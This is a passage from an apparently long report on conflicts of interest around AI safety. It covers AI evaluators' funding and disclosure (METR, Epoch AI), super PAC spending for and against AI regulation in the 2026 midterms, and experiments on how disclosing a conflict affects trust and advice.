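Their most important disclosure is in a footnote. They knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future accidents, and they wrote that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. METR had similarly admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected the design of the exercise, including an option for participants to leave silently.

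The hope of future access is a conflict of interest, even though no money changed hands. The authors deserve credit for stating it, but readers can't tell which sentences they softened, or by how much.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislators force companies to accept one after serious incidents. This would address the conflict better than disclosure, because investigators with a legal right to access would not need to stay on good terms with the company.

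The investigation also provides less independent confirmation than the involvement of two organizations suggests. Redwood's version of the report by Wijk and colleagues identifies Ryan Greenblatt as Redwood's chief scientist, and METR's version adds that he was under contract to METR. METR's website has since listed him among its technical staff.

### METR's rules on money

METR lists a broad set of supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from the AI Security Institute, and a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR does not name Coefficient Giving, though its list includes "many others". Losing any one of these funders would probably hurt METR much less than losing Coefficient Giving would hurt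 Redwood.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. Its rule on employee donations used to be less strict. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

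The stricter rule is more convincing because it costs METR money. METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and Barnes explained that the companies' rapidly rising pay had made fundraising a constraint on hiring. The AI boom that raised METR's costs has also made the companies' employees rich, and METR refuses their donations.

METR's ban applies to AI company employees but not investors, and METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances. METR also accepts money from pooled funds, where the original donors are harder to trace. A grant from Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund, a charitable fund that holds Anthropic shares, might not technically come from an AI company, but accepting one would defeat much of the purpose of the ban.

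Barnes also had a personal tie to OpenAI, where she used to work. She wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. When she left the company, she signed a non-disparagement agreement, which lawyers later told her was probably unenforceable. Selling the shares removed her financial stake, but a promise not to criticize a company can also affect an evaluator's judgment, at least until the evaluator learns it is unenforceable.

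Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, takes a different view in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It thinks that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as in more established industries, and that a conflict-of-interest policy should manage the risks. One advantage of fees over free access is that both sides know what they owe each other. But an evaluator that depends on fees has a reason to keep its clients happy, and METR's experience suggests that even an unpaid evaluator feels some of this pressure.

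### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress, was slower to disclose its ties. It created FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems for testing AI models' mathematical skills. On 20 December 2024 it revealed that OpenAI had supported the work, and the following month drew criticism for not saying so sooner, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

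The sponsorship matters because OpenAI's own models compete on tests like this one. A sponsor that can also see the problems could train a model on them and get a score that overstates the model's ability. Readers therefore need to know who has seen the problems as well as who paid for them. Neither OpenAI's funding nor its access would change how hard the problems are for other companies' models, so the late disclosure was a much better reason to distrust OpenAI's score than to discard the test.

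On its *Funders* page, Epoch AI commits to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreements with industry, which would cover both the money and access to the problems. But it doesn't say how soon it will disclose them, and people had complained about the delay. The page names companies that have worked with Epoch, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't give the amounts they paid and may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000.

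OpenAI kept working with Epoch after the dispute, and their joint projects in 2026 included an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch says that before it takes on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. Having several competing companies as clients should also make it easier for Epoch to risk offending one of them.

Epoch depends much more on Coefficient Giving. The nine grants listed between June 2022 and October 2026 total $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Nearly half of that came from a single $22.7 million grant in October 2026. Coefficient Giving also gave $8.5 million in April 2025, three months after the criticism and about twice its grant of a year earlier. Epoch evidently kept its main source of money despite the late disclosure.

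Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that any gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it means an organization that measures AI progress makes money when investors become more optimistic about AI. The amounts are probably too small to matter much. If Epoch held, say, $5 million in these stocks and one of its reports raised their price by 1%, it would gain $50,000, far less than it would lose by damaging its reputation with Coefficient Giving.

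### Whether the movement funds itself

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that effective altruism has become mainly a way of supporting a self-selecting community around the technology industry. He writes that Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risk, most of it AI safety, while about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. This was a marked change for a funder that had given more to global health than to any other cause over its history.

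The figures show that Coefficient Giving's priorities have changed, but not that it favors insiders. Any funder that spends heavily on AI safety will pay AI safety researchers, many of whom are effective altruists because the movement took up the subject early. Davis would have a stronger case if he could show that Coefficient Giving had turned down good proposals from outsiders. Epoch relies on one foundation, so it fits his description fairly well, but METR fits it less well because it has money from Pew and Packard.

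Davis also says that AI safety is one of the least economically neglected problems in history, now that Anthropic is worth around $1.5 trillion. This confuses the company's value with a safety budget. The $1.5 trillion is what investors think Anthropic's future profits are worth, and most of those profits will presumably come from selling AI.

His better argument is that safety research often makes AI models more capable. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. If he is right, some grants increase the value of the companies whose shareholders will fund the next grants. This is a problem for research on training methods, but much less so for work like METR's, which mostly measures what models can already do.

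KSL reports some evidence against the charge. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving increased its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. Berger said that month that he did not expect his foundation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in spending the new wealth. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too much on one funder. For AI safety this seems optimistic, at least for now. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders to start more AI safety organizations through *Project Tailwind*, an open call that may attract people from outside the movement. But the new organizations would presumably begin with the same main funder as Redwood and Epoch.

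## Super PACs for and against AI regulation

Money made in AI funded both safety research and campaign advertising in the 2026 midterm elections. Two networks of political groups did most of the election spending. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute could still call its lobbying tiny compared with the technology industry's. By 2026, groups on the safety side were spending tens of millions of dollars on elections, some of which came from people at Anthropic.

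The rival networks both support some rules, such as protections for children online, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, says he wants a national framework for regulating AI. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. The networks mainly disagree about what states may do until Congress passes such a law.

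### Structure and disclosure

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it names its donors and does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future is a super PAC launched in August 2025. Its founders modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency-industry group that helped friendly candidates in both parties and attacked hostile ones.

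Public First is centered on a nonprofit, Public First Action. As a 501(c)(4), it may take part in politics without publicly naming its donors. Former congressmen Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central group | Super PAC | Nonprofit, Public First Action |
| Must it name its donors? | Yes | No |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
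| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Other groups | Build American AI, a nonprofit | Public First PAC, for both parties |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($50M); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25M) | Anthropic ($40M, barred from election use) |

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had led the campaign against SB 1047, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Reuters reported their totals in *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

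Someone who gives $1 million directly to Jobs and Democracy appears by name in its filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). If the same person gives the money to Public First Action, which passes it on, the filings list only Public First Action. Leading the Future has a similar but smaller disclosure gap, because Build American AI can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

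David Sacks, who had accused AI safety donors of secretly shaping public opinion, backed Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that could also keep its donors secret. The group planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

Meta separately funded super PACs to influence state AI policy in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another for California's legislative races, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

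### What Anthropic's money paid for

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. News outlets took this to be election money, as in Bloomberg Government's headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Neither organization had mentioned this restriction before, and Anthropic did so only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) stated the restriction openly and extended it to state and local races.

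Anthropic's restriction makes Public First's secrecy about its donors more of a problem. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes filings showing that Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs. If it kept to Anthropic's terms, all of this money came from other donors, whom it doesn't name. In that case, Anthropic is the only large donor voters can identify, and they can't tell who paid for the election ads.

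Anthropic's gifts may still have helped with elections indirectly. Money for public education can cover work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund, and it can raise the legal limit on political spending. A 501(c)(4) may not make politics its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must spend less than half of its money on politics. About $60 million of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by June came from donors other than Anthropic. With that $60 million alone, it could spend just under $30 million on politics. Adding Anthropic's $40 million, all of it for education, raises the limit to just under $50 million.

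Some election money did come from Anthropic's staff. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May to Public First PAC, which could use it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). That super PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Jobs and Democracy was spending heavily on one race in Manhattan at the time.

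### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a New York State assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. He finished second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, on 23 June.

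An early advertisement against Bores did address AI policy, arguing that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", WYSU reported. But Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act in its final form, after Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties. It opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a tougher version, according to CNBC. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but the network did not run a comparable campaign against him.

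Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that both networks were sending a signal to other politicians (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). In his view, Leading the Future wanted them to expect an attack if they led a push for regulation without the industry, and Public First wanted them to expect help. His argument explains why a network would spend $8 million to keep one junior member out of Congress.

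The $8 million probably isn't why Bores lost. Observers expected his main rival, Lasher, to win, and Lasher had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Together with Leading the Future's spending, that made about $18 million against Bores or for Lasher. Bores had about the same amount behind him, with about $15 million from Public First and $3.3 million from a super PAC that the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen had launched. These totals leave out the candidates' own campaigns, but neither side seems to have greatly outspent the other.

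Leading the Future gained little on policy. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, and told both sets of backers that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Bores blamed his defeat on "AI oligarchs" who had spent over $10 million, but groups supporting him had spent considerably more, and their donors included a billionaire and an AI company's chief executive.

Published totals for this race range from $21.3 million to more than $29 million.

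| Total | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| $21.3M | The two networks, by an analysis of FEC records |
| $23M | The two networks, $15M for Bores and $8M against |
| $27M | Other pro-safety super PACs as well, giving $19M for Bores |
| Over $29M | AI and technology groups generally |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives the lowest figure. That figure covers the same two networks as the $23 million figure, so late or amended filings may explain the gap. Larsen's group accounts for most of the difference between $23 million and $27 million.

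### Advertisements that left out AI

In other races, the ads often did not mention AI. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both networks adapted their messages to each party's voters. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future ultimately paid for both messages. In Texas, Public First's affiliates ran a pro-Trump message for one candidate and one critical of Trump for another.

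Super PACs are free to do this, and a group that wants to win an election has good reason to talk about what voters care about. But as a result, a victory for one of these candidates is almost no evidence of whether voters agreed with the network on AI. Voters who saw the ad also don't learn from it why the donor was interested in the candidate.

Public First Action also ran a different kind of ad, which did mention AI. One told voters that New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call and urge him to support AI safeguards. Transformer noted that the ad may not count as political activity under tax rules because it did not tell anyone how to vote. Such an ad could lawfully count as public education and still help a congressman in an election year.

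### How much the networks spent

Overall totals vary for similar reasons. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites $79 million from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, while the networks' totals in NDTV Profit add up to $117 million.

| Total | Period | What it covers | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $44M | To the end of June | Two networks, 40 congressional candidates | CNBC |
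| $50.7M | The primaries | Two networks | Sledge |
| $79M | Whole campaign | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| $117M | Whole campaign | Leading the Future ($54M) and Public First ($63M) | NDTV Profit |

The $63 million is Public First's own figure, much more than the $24.3 million that Public First Action had passed to its super PACs. It probably includes late spending and issue ads the nonprofit paid for itself. Leading the Future's $54 million may also include spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million it spent on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race.

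Fundraising claims are less reliable than spending figures. Leading the Future said in spring that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. By 14 October its main committee had reported receiving about $76 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Nearly all of that, $75 million, came from a16z, its founders and the Brockmans. Part of the difference is presumably pledges, including a second $25 million that the Brockmans never gave. Some of the money may also have gone to Build American AI.

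Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, including $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission. Adding its payments to theirs would count the transferred money twice.

### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races still uncalled. Its candidate in one of those races, Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, has since lost to the Democrat Scott Colom, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). Leading the Future will therefore finish with 41 or 42 wins (85% or 88%). Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won (59%).

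This does not show that Leading the Future's money was more effective, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. To illustrate how large a gap this can create with invented numbers, suppose that candidates in safe seats win 97% of the time and candidates in close races win half the time, with or without an AI group's help.

| | Safe seats | Close races | Expected winners | Success rate |
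| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 40 | 8 | 42.8 of 48 | 89% |
| Network B | 5 | 12 | 10.9 of 17 | 64% |

Network A looks far more successful, although neither network changed a single result.

The word "safe" can also be misleading, because a seat that is safe for a party in November may have a fierce primary. The two networks had spent $52.6 million on safe seats by late September, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*. That total includes the Bores race, which was far from safe for him. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's count.

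A better test would compare each candidate's result with forecasts made before the money arrived. White's tracker partly does this by separating competitive races from those with a clear favorite. It also reports money separately from races won, though it counts cryptocurrency and AI money together. In the election-night copy of the tracker in *Election results*, the donors achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), but 28% of the money went to the losing side. The losses were fewer but more expensive, so counting winners makes the spending look more successful than it was.

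Leading the Future's candidate lost in the competitive general election where it spent the most. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Stan. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline." Democrats gained eight Senate seats that year, so Graham might have lost even without any AI money in the race.

Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Most of Leading the Future's candidates also won, so Carson overstated the results in calling them "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. But the winners Leading the Future backed may not vote as its donors want. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that the donors opposed, and McAdams called for federal guardrails.

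Leading the Future has an easier task in Congress, however. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so it only has to keep enough members from supporting one. White argued to WYSU that money can also influence members it did not help, if they avoid the subject for fear of an attack. This deterrence is hard to test because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. Public opinion works against the group. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

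### Scrutiny of both networks

Among the main criticisms, the only formal complaint was against Leading the Future. In May, the watchdog Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to act against two super PACs in its network, Think Big and American Mission. It alleged that they hid whom they were paying by sending nearly all their money through two shell companies, according to its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). Each had paid more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total, to corporations registered in Delaware on the same day with mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

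The complaint concerns suppliers, not donors, and does not prove a violation. The public knows more about Leading the Future's donors than about Public First's.

Brockman drew the most personal criticism. OpenAI's executives were publicly calling for federal safety rules while he funded a group that opposed rules likely to "unduly constrain or delay" AI development. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to counter Leading the Future, accused such leaders of paying "lip service to regulation". OpenAI replied that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity. Brockman had written in 2025 that being pro-AI did not mean being against regulation.

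The pressure had some effect. After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected. Brockman told staff that the super PAC had become a distraction and that he had no plans to give more. The investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, also said he would not donate again. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited progressives' campaign to make the group "toxic". In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

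Some critics looked at only one side. The advocacy group Demand Progress launched a tracker, AI Money Watch, that covers only Leading the Future, according to Common Dreams. White, Koltai and Sledge covered both networks, as did Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which counted gifts from Anthropic, Brockman and a16z in a single total of more than $180 million. The most damaging report about Public First came from Transformer, despite its ties to Coefficient Giving. Transformer said the network might be "a paper tiger" and reported that the group's spokesperson would not say how much of its money it could use for elections.

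Carson has said that Public First Action's donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. This is some evidence that the group isn't simply a front for Anthropic. But he didn't name these donors or say how much they gave, so the public can't verify where most of the $60 million came from.

### Whether the safety side still stands apart from industry

White told WYSU that the two networks' antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Lasher, who won his race and supports AI regulation, likewise spoke of "the two big AI companies". This is a simplification, since neither company paid directly for the ads in his race.

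Anthropic (2026) denied that the policies it was funding were for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. It also wanted transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so small rivals would be exempt. This is a good answer on transparency, but a less convincing one on export controls for advanced chips, which Public First Action also supports. Those controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic may sincerely favor them for national security reasons, but it also has a commercial interest in them.

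The super PACs create no new conflict of interest for an outside expert who took no money from either network. But before 2026, people on the safety side could say that the companies were buying political influence while their own side relied on argument and foundation grants. That is no longer true of the groups campaigning for safety laws.

The money also makes politicians' support for those laws less informative. Representative Valerie Foushee's interest in AI oversight clearly predates the money, since she signed the 2023 letter questioning how the US AI Safety Institute would fund outside research. In 2026 she narrowly won her primary with about $1.6 million in help from Jobs and Democracy, and she now co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Colleagues who see her support a safety bill must now consider that a safety-funded group helped her keep her seat, just as they would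 consider Leading the Future's help to a member who opposed the bill.

Public First Action could answer much of the criticism by naming its large donors. Some of them have an understandable reason to object. OpenAI demanded funding records from several of its nonprofit critics in 2025, and a donor who works there might fear for their job. But someone who gives $5 million to a campaign has a weaker claim to privacy than someone who gives $50. Publishing only gifts above a threshold such as $100,000 would protect most employees and still show who paid for the campaign.

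## How experts replied, what it did to their standing, and who was scrutinized

Public First Action answered questions about its anonymous donors by naming three companies where some of them worked. This weakens the suspicion that Anthropic paid for everything, but it doesn't identify any donor. Several replies in the other nine cases may have been accurate, but they also answered a different charge from the one the critics had made.

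| Case | Main charge | Interest | Disclosure | Reply | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon fellows | Dependence on a funder | Open Philanthropy's grants | Placements public, funding share withheld | Host offices direct the work | More fellows each year |
| RAND and the AI Safety Institute | Funder's influence, ties to Anthropic | $32M in grants, seats on Anthropic's trust | Grants public | Matheny and Christiano left the trust | Grants continued; Trump repealed the order |
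| TESCREAL | Shared ideology | No financial interest needed | Writings public | The seven ideologies conflict | Dispute unresolved |
| Future of Life Institute | Hidden wealth | Cryptocurrency worth about $542M | In tax and EU filings | No strings attached; industry spends more | More campaigning |
| Dan Hendrycks | Personal stake | Gray Swan shares | After he testified | Divested | Kept his main posts |
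| SB 1047's opponents | Personal stake | Li's startup, a16z's portfolio | In the press and a16z's letter, not in Li's article | None known from Li | Newsom chose Li to advise him |
| OpenAI's nonprofit critics | Secret funding from Musk | None found | Partial | Denied it and objected | Legal costs; SB 53 became law |
| Effective altruism under Trump | Ideology, regulatory capture | Some donors' Anthropic shares | Mostly public | Explained itself | Public worry about AI grew |
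| Evaluators | Dependence on funders and companies | Grants, access to models | Detailed from METR, late from Epoch | Published terms, limited donations | Funders and companies kept working with them |
| Super PACs | Buying influence | Tens of millions from AI investors and staff | Full for one network's super PACs, little for the other's nonprofit | Gifts were personal or restricted | Two large donors stopped giving |

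Only two of the ten cases centered on one person's shares, and both came from the fight over SB 1047.

### Which reply answers which charge

**Divestment** is the only reply that removes a personal financial stake. Hendrycks gave up all his Gray Swan shares, and METR's founder sold her OpenAI shares. David Sacks' firm sold only part of its AI holdings, so part of his conflict remained. Divestment also can't change the past, so it could not resolve the complaint that Hendrycks had testified before the public knew about his company.

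Recusal and resignation work when someone's two roles conflict. Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano both left Anthropic's trust, which ended their formal ties to the company. Ending a tie this way is much less practical for a funder whose spouse works at Anthropic.

Disclosing a conflict of interest answers only the charge of concealment. METR told readers that it wanted AI companies to keep inviting investigators in, but disclosing that interest did not remove it.

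A denial is more credible when someone can check it. In a formal response, Encode's lawyer denied that Encode had some of the documents OpenAI wanted about Elon Musk, and a court could have punished a lie. Open Philanthropy said money did not motivate it, but nobody can check that, and it could still have a conflict of interest even if the statement were true.

Several organizations and donors used legal separation. Horizon became its own nonprofit, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a charitable vehicle, and Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its gifts on elections. Such arrangements can show that a donor isn't giving orders or personally profiting. But each new organization makes the money harder to trace, which can lead to accusations of concealment.

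A **counterattack** doesn't address the speaker's own interest. When the Future of Life Institute compared its lobbying with the technology industry's, it was right about the industry but explained nothing about its own endowment. The comparison is still useful to a legislator who has to choose between two advisers with conflicts of interest.

None of these replies works well when the criticism is about an expert's worldview. An expert can prove that they have sold shares, but not that they have abandoned a worldview, and they have no obligation to abandon it if they think it is correct.

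Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", because for many years global health has received much more money than AI. That is right about the movement's history, but in 2025 Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, spent about three times as much on long-term and existential risk as on global health.

Experts accused of shared ideology can do somewhat better by pointing to their record. It helps if they held the same view before anyone paid them, or have publicly opposed a funder on something that mattered to it. They can also state what evidence would change their mind. Fair-minded readers can assess all of this, but no single step settles the charge the way a completed sale settles one about a financial stake.

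### What an allegation does to belief

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues measured how different attacks on scientists affect what people believe. They ran the experiment first with 439 college students and then with 199 American adults. Participants rated scientific claims on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". For half of the test claims, they also read a sentence attacking the evidence, the scientist or both.

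The claims were invented or obscure, so that participants would have no firm opinions about them. In one, a Dr. Martinez reported that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some participants read that his study had no control group. Others read that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years.

The table shows how far average support fell, in points on the scale, compared with the same claims without an attack.

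| Attack | Students | Adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The study was flawed | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data for this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

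The first four attacks did not differ reliably in their effect, so an allegation about money did about as much damage as a flaw in the evidence or an accusation of fraud. The last two attacks, which were insults about competence, had no clear effect.

Participants seem to have given the conflict of interest too much weight relative to the flaws. A cancer study without a control group is close to worthless. A consulting fee is a reason for some doubt, but in the 2017 Cochrane review, company-sponsored drug studies reported favorable efficacy results only about 27% more often than other studies.

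The effect on an AI expert's credibility is probably smaller than in the experiment by Barnes and colleagues, because most people have already heard something about AI risk and would not base their opinion on two sentences. The conflict in the experiment was also unusually direct, since the scientist's finding favored the company that paid him. Hendrycks's tie to Gray Swan is fairly similar, but a professor's foundation grant is not. The experiment also gave the accused scientist no chance to reply, so its results can't show whether divestment or disclosure restores credibility.

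In Australia, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse case, in which the scientist's critic has the conflict of interest, in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*. They ran the same experiment with three groups: 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the general public. Each participant read 16 short news items in which a scientist made a claim and a critic called it debatable. In half the items, the critic had a vested interest, such as working for a company that made weight loss pills.

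All three groups trusted the scientist more when the critic came from a different field. The critic's interests mattered much less. Students trusted the scientist slightly more when the critic had a vested interest (6.32 out of 10, against 6.05), though the paper's abstract reports an effect only on their belief in the claim. The critic's interests made mostly no difference to the other two groups.

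Together, the two experiments suggest that people mark down a scientist who makes a claim and has a conflict of interest, but hardly notice when the scientist's critic has one. The difference may also come from presentation, because Barnes and colleagues described the conflict in a whole sentence, while the Australian news items only mentioned an employer or a rival theory. If so, adding World Labs to Fei-Fei Li's author note might have made little difference to most of her readers.

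Neither experiment isolates the charge of shared ideology. The Australian one counted attachment to a rival theory as a vested interest, but it combined items about such attachment with items about money.

### What disclosure does to advice

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as either "estimators" or "advisers". Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

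In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the estimators were told this in only one of those two groups. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
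| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more. Their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right, but there were large individual errors in both directions. The differences in earnings between the hidden and disclosed groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

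Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call "moral licensing".

The coin experiment had a flaw because people tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes made their estimates more accurate. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers overstated the prices by 24% on average when their conflict was hidden and by 34% when it was disclosed. Estimators again earned less after disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011).

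Loewenstein and colleagues also describe experiments in which advisers could gain by recommending the worse of two lotteries. The bad recommendation was followed by 52% of people when the adviser hid this interest and by 81% when the adviser disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after disclosure, but they felt awkward about rejecting it because that would imply the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased if they could choose in private, wait before choosing, or learn of the interest from someone other than the adviser. Legislators usually vote some time after a hearing and often hear about a witness's interests from a reporter, so this pressure is probably weaker in Congress.

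Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias, at least when advisers have a reputation to protect, when listeners can punish bad advice, or when a profession has strong ethical norms. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, because advisers knew the correct range and listeners could often see afterwards that the advice was outside it. Cain was defending his own earlier work. The IPCC would count that as bias rather than a conflict of interest, and the article declares no conflicts.

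His objection holds up well in AI policy because nobody knows the true probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. A witness who overstates or understates it can always say they believed the figure. Cain and Banker think most biased advisers do believe what they say.

According to Loewenstein and colleagues, disclosure helped people weigh a conflicted opinion only when they received a second opinion at the same time, labels showed which of the two was conflicted, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A Senate committee can easily hear two witnesses together and ask both who pays them. Finding an unconflicted witness would be harder when a single foundation funds most AI safety work and companies fund much of the research at universities.

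Disclosure rules may do more good by changing what experts accept than by informing readers. Loewenstein and colleagues note that the benefits of publishing health and safety information have come more often from how the organizations it describes respond than from how readers do. For example, METR refused donations from AI company employees and Hendrycks took a $1 salary at xAI, so each avoided an interest they would otherwise have had to explain.

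### Polls of trust

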